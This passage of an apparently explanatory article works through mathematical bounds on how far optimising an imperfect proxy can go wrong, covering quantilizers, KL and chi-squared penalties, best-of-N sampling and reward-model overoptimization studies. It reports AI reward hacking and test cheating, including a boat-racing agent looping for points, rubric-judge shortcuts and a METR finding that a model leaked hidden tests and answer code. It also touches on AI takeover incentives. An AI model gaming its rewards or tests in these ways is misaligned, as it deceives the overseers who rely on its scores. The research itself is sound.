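With δ = 0.001, the proxy can be wrong by at most 0.01 on an option that comes up one time in ten, but by as much as 1,000 on an option that comes up one time in a million. On an option that never comes up, the proxy can be wrong by any amount.

We can still get a guarantee if the agent's behaviour stays close to the reference distribution. The strength of the guarantee depends on how we measure closeness.

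### Capping the density ratio

Let π(x) be the probability that the agent picks x, and suppose the density ratio π(x)/p(x) is never above C. Then the agent's expected absolute error is

Σ π(x)|e(x)| ≤ C × Σ p(x)|e(x)| = Cδ.

The proof of the 2ε bound carries over. If the agent maximises expected proxy utility among all ways of choosing that respect the cap, it loses at most 2Cδ compared with the best of those ways. This comparison is weaker than the earlier one because the cap may prevent the agent from always choosing the best option. With C = 100, for example, an agent can pick a one-in-a-million option with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

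Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind in 2015 and called it a *quantilizer*. It ranks the options by proxy utility and samples from the top fraction q according to the reference probabilities. Each option in that fraction is chosen with 1/q times its reference probability, and the others are never chosen. The expected error is therefore at most δ/q. With δ = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this bound is 0.1.

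The reference distribution is typically what a person would do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, gives the example of a maximiser whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. If a human trader's choices would cause a crash one time in ten million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most one time in 100,000.

A quantilizer also does well in the earlier example of a million options, one of which is badly overrated. If the options are equally likely under the reference distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the top 10,000 and averages about 0.995. With q = 0.001 it averages 0.9985, but with q = 0.00001 it picks from only ten options and the average drops to 0.90.

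### What does a quantilizer give up?

A smaller q raises the proxy score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference options are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.001. The top fraction has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true utility is

1 − q/2 − 0.001/q.

The guarantee is about 0.50 for q = 1 (pure imitation) and about 0.90 for q = 0.01. It is highest, at about 0.955, when q ≈ 0.045.

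The loss is much larger when good options are rare. If one in ten billion of a person's plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan at most once in 100 million tries on average, even if the proxy scores such plans with perfect accuracy.

Taylor proved that this sacrifice is unavoidable in her setting, where the proxy leaves out a cost that is never negative and averages at most k under the reference distribution. However we choose, the worst-case expected cost is k times the highest density ratio, because all of the hidden cost could come from the option whose probability has risen by the largest factor. If we cap that ratio, we get the highest proxy utility by giving the top-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, restates these results.

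The same argument counts against an agent that maximises its proxy minus a penalty for unusual actions, because it usually still chooses a single action. If a person would take that action one time in a million, the guarantee is a million times worse than for imitation.

But a quantilizer isn't always the right choice. If the hidden cost can never exceed c, a maximiser loses at most c to it, which may be less than the quantilizer's bound of k/q. And if the proxy leaves out benefits as well as costs, *When to use quantilization* argues that knowing their net average isn't enough. For example, if half of the options have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000, the net average is 0, but the top fraction could consist entirely of options with the hidden cost. Only imitation then has a guarantee. The bound of δ/q avoids this problem because δ averages absolute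 errors, which can't cancel.

The guarantee also fails if the reference distribution changes, as it did when the nail factories responded to the planners' reward. Another example, from a discussion under the post, is a school that hires at random from the teachers whose pupils score above some threshold. Teachers who know the rule can teach to the test.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. An agent that quantilizes with q = 0.1 every day for ten days can make a particular ten-day sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If each day's error depends only on that day's action, the expected total error is at most 100 times the daily average. If harm comes only from a combination of actions, the bound is ten billion times the average error of whole sequences. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes and gives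 a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so the computation isn't qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

### Capping the average density ratio

A cap on the density ratio is strict because a single option can violate it. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is instead the average density ratio over the agent's own choices, minus 1. An agent that copies the reference distribution has χ² = 0, and a quantilizer has χ² = 1/q − 1.

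Let s be the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error under the reference distribution. We can write the agent's expected absolute error as the reference average of (π/p) × |e|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The average of (π/p)² under the reference distribution is the same as the average of π/p under the agent's behaviour, which is 1 + χ². So

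expected absolute error ≤ s√(1 + χ²).

For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the chi-squared bound is 10s and the density-ratio bound is 100δ. But s is never smaller than δ, and squaring the errors makes it much larger than δ when the error is concentrated in a few options. If every error has size 0.001, the chi-squared bound is 0.01 and the density-ratio bound is 0.1. In the million-option example, δ is 0.0000011 but s is 0.0011, so the chi-squared bound is 0.011 and the density-ratio bound is 0.00011.

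### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They don't assume a uniform error bound, because in many realistic cases the two rewards are arbitrarily far apart in some states. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

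In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the true reward falls as journeys take longer. Average speed is a reasonable proxy as long as people drive normally. But the cars that maximise it block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. We can derive it by shifting and rescaling both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. If we subtract r times the true reward from the proxy reward, the remainder has variance 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz again, changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this to the remainder gives

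proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²),

and therefore

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the new policy raises the proxy reward by 1.8 standard deviations. The true reward then rises by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If r is 0.5 instead, the guaranteed gain falls to about 0.14. If r is 0.8 but the proxy gain is only 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.25.

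The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The relevant distribution for a policy is its *occupancy measure*, or how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. AI developers usually compare only the actions chosen in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated insulin pump, whose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, to show why this can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

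They trained policies in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
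| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

AI training usually uses a KL penalty, which measures closeness differently. For the chatbot, penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, because each response is a single decision.

Without a penalty, the optimised policy did worse than the base policy in all five environments. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, it did better in all five, although in the pandemic simulation it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The advantage over KL comes mainly from comparing occupancy instead of actions. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited did better still, at −10.24. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties is smaller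 than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

These figures are for the best penalty strength of each type, judged by the true reward, which a designer couldn't normally observe. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it directly because they found it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

### What does a KL limit guarantee?

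The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, over the agent's own choices, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio. Because of the logarithm, making an option a million times as likely adds only about 14 times as much to this average as making it e (about 2.7) times as likely.

If the absolute error is capped at B, a limit on KL does give a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most √(KL/2). The error ranges over an interval of length at most 2B, so its average changes by at most

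2B × √(KL/2) = B√(2KL).

For B = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02, the average error rises by at most 0.2. Once the divergence reaches 2, the bound is 2B, which already follows from the cap. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, so this bound gives no useful limit for it. The density-ratio bound is still useful there if δ is small.

A similar bound holds for normal errors, even though they have no cap. If they have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the agent's expected error is at most σ√(2KL). This is the earlier bound of σ√(2 ln n) for the best of n options, with KL in place of ln n.

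### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, the average error can be very large even if the KL divergence is tiny. Suppose the errors follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, so a share 1/t² of options have an error above t, and their average error is 2t. An agent copies the reference distribution except that it picks these options more often, raising their total probability from 1/t² to 50/t. This raises the average error by about 50/t × 2t = 100, whatever t is.

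| Threshold t | Reference probability of an error above t | Agent's probability | KL divergence | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 | 0.061 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 20,000 | 0.00084 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 2 million | 0.000011 | 100 |

By choosing a large enough t, the agent can make the KL divergence as small as it likes. If the errors are independent of the true utility, the proxy score rises by 100 and the true utility doesn't change. The same works for any number in place of 100. With normal errors and σ = 1, a KL divergence of 0.061 would permit a rise of at most 0.35.

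The construction works because KL grows only with the logarithm of how much the agent inflates a probability, while the error it gains grows in proportion to t. However, χ² is about 2,500 in all three rows of the table, so a modest cap on it would exclude these policies. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound still doesn't apply here, because it requires a finite average squared error, and this Pareto law doesn't have one.

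Kwa and colleagues also prove the result for language models that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. They think that if developers subtract a fixed multiple of KL from the proxy reward, KL and proxy reward will probably grow together, and true utility may grow too. They are more pessimistic about holding KL at a fixed target. Once most of the proxy reward comes from rare, enormous errors, an agent can make those errors larger only by making them rarer or by letting its ordinary responses get worse, and worse ordinary responses lose it less proxy reward.

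A bounded reward would rule out the heavy tail, but it can also misrepresent what is at stake. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent with a bounded reward has little or no incentive to distinguish very large gains or losses from even larger ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, but the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with a chatbot average of 0.33. Using that sequence for 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

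That search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail further out. Light tails wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the error may depend on the true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence is why true performance fell in earlier experiments that heavily optimised a reward model.

### Stopping before the proxy turns bad

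Another approach is to limit how far the agent optimises. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* does this for the case where the angle between the proxy and true reward functions is known only to be at most θ.

The method treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies along that direction. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Optimisation moves the point straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then along that side in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Moving straight always raises the true reward if θ, the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, is below 90 degrees, but moving along a side may lower it, as in Garrabrant's example of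 the circle.

Suppose the agent is about to take a step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true direction lies a further θ away on the other side, at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step is safe as long as this total is at most 90 degrees. In terms of the proxy, this means

proxy gain per unit of distance ≥ sin θ × length of the proxy reward vector.

The agent stops as soon as the gain falls below this level. For θ = 20 degrees, it stops when the proxy is rising at less than 34% of the rate on the straight part. For θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 87%.

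The paper also bounds the regret of an agent that stops at the first side it hits. If both reward vectors have length 1, moving a distance d in the proxy's direction raises the true reward by at least d cos θ. The best policy can't beat the starting policy by more than the greatest distance between any two policies, so the agent's regret is at most that greatest distance minus d cos θ. This guarantee is weak if the agent hits a side early, because d is then small.

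*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tests the stopping rule on small simulated worlds, including grids, random transition tables and branching trees, with 30,400 combinations of settings and reward functions. Under full optimisation, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

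A fair objection is that the rule stops too soon. It stops when any one reward function within the angle θ would start to decrease, even though most of the others would keep rising. In about four-fifths of the simulations, there was no fall to prevent. The paper accepts this and recommends the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. Stopping early lost less reward when θ was small, but someone has to know that θ is small. If the true angle is larger than the one given to the agent, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

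### Picking the best of N samples

Developers of language models often limit optimisation more simply by using *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response can be picked only if it is among the N samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. The expected absolute error is therefore at most Nδ. It is also at most s√N, because 1 + χ² can't exceed the highest density ratio.

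Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a regret bound. They compare the chosen response with those of some better policy, and call the average density ratio of that policy relative to the original model its *coverage coefficient*, K. A small K means that the model already produces good responses fairly often. For rewards between 0 and R, and up to constant factors, the regret is at most

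RK ln(R/s)/N + s√N,

provided N is large enough compared with K. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises, for the same reason that a longer search through the million options first helped and then did harm.

With the best choice of N, the regret bound is proportional to s to the power of 2/3, where s is the proxy's root-mean-square error. Ignoring logarithms, reducing s by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of only about 100. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can't do better in general. However, if the comparison policy's highest density ratio is also small, the regret is nearly proportional to s.

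They also prove a limit for every method that knows only s and the coverage. For K of at least 16, there are always cases in which the regret is at least

¼ × s√K.

With s = 0.01, this is 0.025 if K is 100 and 0.25 if K is 10,000. Without further information about the reward, a more careful algorithm can't make up for a model that rarely produces good responses.

### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It relies on *pessimism*, which means trusting a high score less when the evidence behind it is thin. Each response keeps its original probability multiplied by the weight

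(score − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative.

The number β sets the strength of the pessimism, and λ is the value that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities exactly maximise the expected score minus a chi-squared penalty.

Suppose a model gives three responses with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the reward model scores them 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With β = 0.1, λ is about 0.43 and the new probabilities are about 0.63, 0.37 and 0.006. The top-scoring response becomes nearly six times as likely but is still rare. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples would choose it almost every time, even if its high score were an error.

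In practice, the method draws N responses, estimates λ from them and then accepts a response with a probability proportional to its weight. Its regret is at most a constant times

s√K + βK + s²/β.

Setting β to s/√K makes all three terms equal to s√K. Because β controls the caution separately from N, drawing more samples can't push the regret above this bound. The number of samples needed is roughly R/β. Simulating the solution for a KL penalty in the same way can take e^(R/β) samples, so with R/β = 20 it can take about 500 million samples instead of about 20.

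The ideal β depends on s and K for the prompt, which a developer normally doesn't know. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best. They used a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples per question. On primary-school maths problems with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%.

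Many of the differences between the two methods weren't statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because the answers were either right or wrong. The best policy then chooses evenly among the correct answers, and its average and highest density ratios are the same. Best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger advantage on tasks such as proofs, where the quality of the reasoning counts as well as the final answer, but they didn't test any.

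## Can a real proxy be shown to be within epsilon everywhere?

We can show that a proxy is within epsilon everywhere if we can check every option, or if we know enough about the error to bound it on the options we haven't checked. The school could check its four reading courses by teaching each for a year and comparing the results with the forecasts, but then it would know the true utilities and wouldn't need the forecasts. Proxies are most useful when there are too many options to check, which is also when it's hardest to show that they are within epsilon everywhere.

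### Why isn't a large random sample enough?

Suppose we draw N options at random from a reference distribution, measure the proxy's error on each one, and never find an error above ε. Let p be the probability that a random draw has an error above ε. The chance that N draws all miss these errors is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN),

which is about 5% when pN = 3. So after N clean tests we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N, but we can't say that it is zero.

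After 10,000 clean tests, for example, p could still be 0.0003, which would mean 300 faulty options out of a million equally likely ones. If only one option in the million is flawed, as in the earlier example, 10,000 tests will miss it 99% of the time. It takes about three million random draws to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is more work than testing every option once.

An error rate of 0.0003 would be low enough for many purposes if the options came up in use as often as they did in the tests. But a maximiser always takes the top-scoring option, so it may pick faulty options much more often, because overrating gives them high scores. Capping the density ratio at C, which a quantilizer does and a maximiser does not, keeps the chance of a faulty choice to at most 3C/N, or 3% for C = 100 and N = 10,000.

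We could look for errors among the highest-scoring options instead of testing at random. This finds overrated options much sooner, but if we find none, a stronger search may still find one.

More examples of the same kind may not help either. Maier and colleagues point out that any finite sample leaves a learning problem underspecified, because far more functions fit the sample than are right everywhere. They mention an image classifier that learned to associate leafy backgrounds with insects, so it can fail when an insect appears somewhere unusual. If nearly all the test photos also show insects on leaves, the classifier will pass the test.

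### What else would we have to know?

A finite number of tests is enough if we know how quickly the error can change. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance between options. We test a grid of options, spaced so that no option is farther than η (eta) from a grid point, and find an error of at most ε₀ at every grid point. For any option x, let g be the nearest grid point. Then

|e(x)| ≤ |e(g)| + |e(x) − e(g)| ≤ ε₀ + Lη.

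This is a uniform bound, so the regret is at most 2(ε₀ + Lη).

For example, suppose each option is a setting of several dials that run from 0 to 1. We divide each dial's range into ten equal parts and test the middle of every resulting cell, so neighbouring test points are 0.1 apart. The table shows the result for ε₀ = 0.01 and L = 0.2.

| Dials | Tests needed | Greatest distance from a test point (η) | Uniform error bound |
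|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.158 | 0.042 |

With ten dials, running one test per second would take more than 300 years. The bound is also weaker, because the corners of a ten-dimensional cell are farther from its centre. Bringing every option back within 0.05 of a test point would take about 10¹⁵ tests.

Finding L is harder. The tests can't determine it, because the steepest change between two tested options gives only a lower bound on L. Suppose the error on a single dial is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.01 halfway between two test points. All ten tests would measure zero error, even though L is at least 200 and the correct bound is therefore at least 10.

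Sometimes we know L for other reasons. For instance, physics may limit how fast a temperature can change as we turn a dial. It's much harder to find a useful L for written text. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and one of them might be fatal. We could measure distance by meaning instead, but we would need a reliable way to tell which differences in meaning matter, which is much of what we wanted the proxy to do.

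With stronger assumptions about the error, we need far fewer tests. If the error is a linear function of ten features plus a constant, 11 well-chosen tests determine it for every option. But those tests can't show that the error has this form, so we would need some other reason to believe it.

### Can we restrict the options instead?

If the agent may choose only from 100 answers that people have already checked, we know the error on every available option. Restricting the options can also exclude good ones, so compared with the best option overall, the regret is at most

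U(best option overall) − U(best permitted option) + 2ε.

In the video game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An AI that learns to maximise the score becomes very good at the game, even though the score isn't exactly what people want. Bricks farther back are worth more points, so the agent has a reason to hit those first, while a person might rather finish the round quickly. This difference hardly matters, because the agent can only move the paddle and, barring a bug, can't get a high score by playing terribly.

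But a small world isn't always enough. OpenAI also trained an agent to maximise its score in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game where better human players tend to score higher. The agent learned to score more by driving in a circle and picking up the same three power-ups over and over, while it kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race. This agent couldn't leave its game either. A restriction works only if it excludes the options whose proxy utility is far above their true utility, and we have to check whether it does.

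### What happens when people optimise real reward models?

A language model can write too many different responses for anyone to test them all, and restricting it to a short list would make it useless for most tasks. Researchers have instead measured how the true score changes when they optimise a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they usually treat the scores of a larger model, called the *gold* model, as the true utility.

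Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used it to mark the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised each proxy by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it earns more reward.

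The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The positive constants α and β differ by method and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 55, for example, the gain would reach zero at about n = 490,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

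In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the same divergence.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

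The fall in the gold score rules out the simple model in which gold scores and errors are normal and independent, because the expected gold score would then keep rising. They think the score fell mainly because optimisation moved the responses away from those they had trained the proxy on.

Researchers can sometimes predict where optimisation turns harmful in a setup they have already measured, although Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate that point in advance. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. But they needed gold scores to fit the curve, and a developer who wants to know what people really value doesn't have those. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

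Human labels wouldn't fully solve this problem, because people can misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Is the pattern still there in newer experiments?

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, and a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

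*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other outcomes that researchers have derived for best-of-n and similar methods: the true score can keep improving, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Which one happens depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a newer kind of proxy, in which a language model judges each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to use throughout training.

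On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

A fall like this puts a lower limit on ε. If the proxy is within ε of true utility everywhere, raising the proxy score can lower true utility by at most 2ε, and the same holds for average scores. So if true utility falls by D while the proxy score rises, ε must be at least D/2. If we treat the stronger judge's score as the true utility, the science result means the cheap judge is off by at least 10.75 points on some answers. Shifting or rescaling its scores can't bring ε below that, since the rescaled scores would still have risen.

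Experiments of this kind can therefore prove that a proxy isn't within a small ε everywhere, but they can't prove that it is. Even if the true score never falls, a harder or different search might still find a large error.

The stronger judge could be wrong too. Yang and colleagues point out that being too harsh by a constant amount couldn't make its score fall while the weaker judge's rose, but its errors might change as the answers change. They examined the criteria that the weaker judge wrongly credited and found signs of template-like shortcuts. For example, a model might learn to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary, because this satisfies the criterion "well-organised" whatever the answer contains.

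Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut works every time. On the science questions, scores then fell by 18.0 or 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Peak scores hardly changed on the medical questions and rose by about two points on the science ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example that doesn't depend on a second judge. It describes training an AI agent with a reward for behaviour that usually goes with good work. Between about step 500 and step 1,000, the training score rose to around 0.50, while the share of held-out questions where the agent's answer exactly matched the correct one fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent looked busy and formatted its answers well, but more of them were wrong. This was a single run, so we can't infer from it how often such failures happen.

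### Would more training data fix it?

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they used the proxy to pick the best of n responses, with n up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n.

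This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Both fitted much better than M or √M, so multiplying the data by a constant factor adds less and less to the peak.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model. They assume that the true utilities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. For every other response, the data give no reason to expect it to be better or worse than average. At best, then, we can find the top response among the relevant ones that appeared in the data, which limits the expected gain to

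σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 0.01, this is about 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The limit applies however we train the proxy. The model also implies a second limit, σ√(2KL), which depends on how far the language model moves, so it makes sense to let KL grow to about ln(pM) and then stop.

Real responses aren't independent, and what a proxy learns from one response can apply to another. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either, although √(ln M) still fitted well. But the experiment measured average gains, not the largest error, and it covered only responses from one 4-billion-parameter model. A proxy could do well on all of these and still be badly wrong about a response from a different model.

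### How much can cheating distort a test score?

METR, which evaluates AI systems, encountered a concentrated error in one of its own scoring rules. It gives models software tasks and estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup.

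METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
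| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose the true utility of an attempt is 1 if the model solves the task as intended and 0 otherwise. A scoring rule that counts even one cheating attempt as a success then has a uniform error of 1, the largest possible, even if it scores every honest attempt correctly.

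However, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours doesn't measure the size of that error. METR estimates the horizon from success rates on tasks of different lengths, and only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Changing a few results on long tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also judged from other evidence that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of the best existing models.

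The result shows that a model can find attempts that a scoring rule badly overrates, even when no one points them out. We can't infer from it why the model cheated, or that it was maximising the test score. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

The tasks already forbade some of these strategies, but they remained among the model's options. Counting cheating as failure corrects the score only when METR detects the cheating. To get a small uniform error, METR would have to detect every successful cheat or make cheating impossible.

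## Does the bound answer the worry that slightly wrong values are disastrous?

The bound rules out disaster if "slightly wrong" means within a small ε on every option the agent can reach. But people who worry about slightly wrong values usually mean values that are nearly complete, or that give the right answer in every situation anyone has seen, and such values can still have a huge ε.

### What is the claim that value is fragile?

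Yudkowsky made the claim in *Value is Fragile*, an essay published on 29 January 2009. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a later forum notice, summarises the argument as saying that an AI's designers could leave out one thing, get everything else right, and still end up with a dull or empty future.

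For example, a mind might have nearly all human values but lack the dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission could be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

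Carlsmith's broader definition covers any two agents whose values differ slightly, not just people and an AI. He doesn't settle whether the claim is true, and he would like to see more rigorous work on when it holds. He also warns against always imagining an AI that wants paperclips, because its values would differ from human values much more than slightly.

One of his examples of more similar values is total and average utilitarianism, in which the best population is the one with the highest total or average welfare, respectively. If the population size is fixed, the same option is always best under both. But an agent that can also choose how many people there are might compare ten billion people with a welfare of 50 each to a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. The larger population has twice the total welfare but only one-fiftieth of the average.

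One forum commenter doubted the general claim that slightly wrong values are disastrous. He said that his best friend's values differ slightly from his own, and that the future would probably still be pretty good if that friend became superintelligent.

### What did Wentworth's reply change?

In his 2024 comment, Wentworth told Carlsmith that the post was missing the 2ε bound. When someone asked how this affected the post's conclusions, he said the part about AI risk mostly stands, with mild changes to the arguments, but the part about niceness and power-sharing changes a lot more.

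One question about AI risk is why an AI would try to take over. One possible reason is that it would dislike a future run by people as much as people would dislike one run by the AI. Suppose the AI's utility function and ours are within 0.01 of each other everywhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies in both directions, so the future that is best for us is at most 0.02 worse for the AI than the future it likes best. If a failed takeover would lower its utility by 0.5, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 96% chance of success. Carlsmith points out that even a tiny gain can be enough when takeover is very easy, so nearly correct values would weaken this incentive but not remove it.

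Niceness, in Carlsmith's sense, means caring to some extent about how things go by another agent's values. Wentworth argues that two agents may understand those values differently. They might agree in every familiar situation and disagree in extreme ones, so a nice agent could do many things for someone that they never wanted. He adds that, in the hardest version of the problem, there may be no clear fact about what an agent's own values imply in situations so far from anything it knows. The true utility U would then have no definite value for some options, and neither would the proxy's error, so we couldn't state the bound's premise that the error is at most epsilon.

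### Is a missing value a small error?

Suppose the value of the future depends on two features, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

U = 0.99a + 0.01b.

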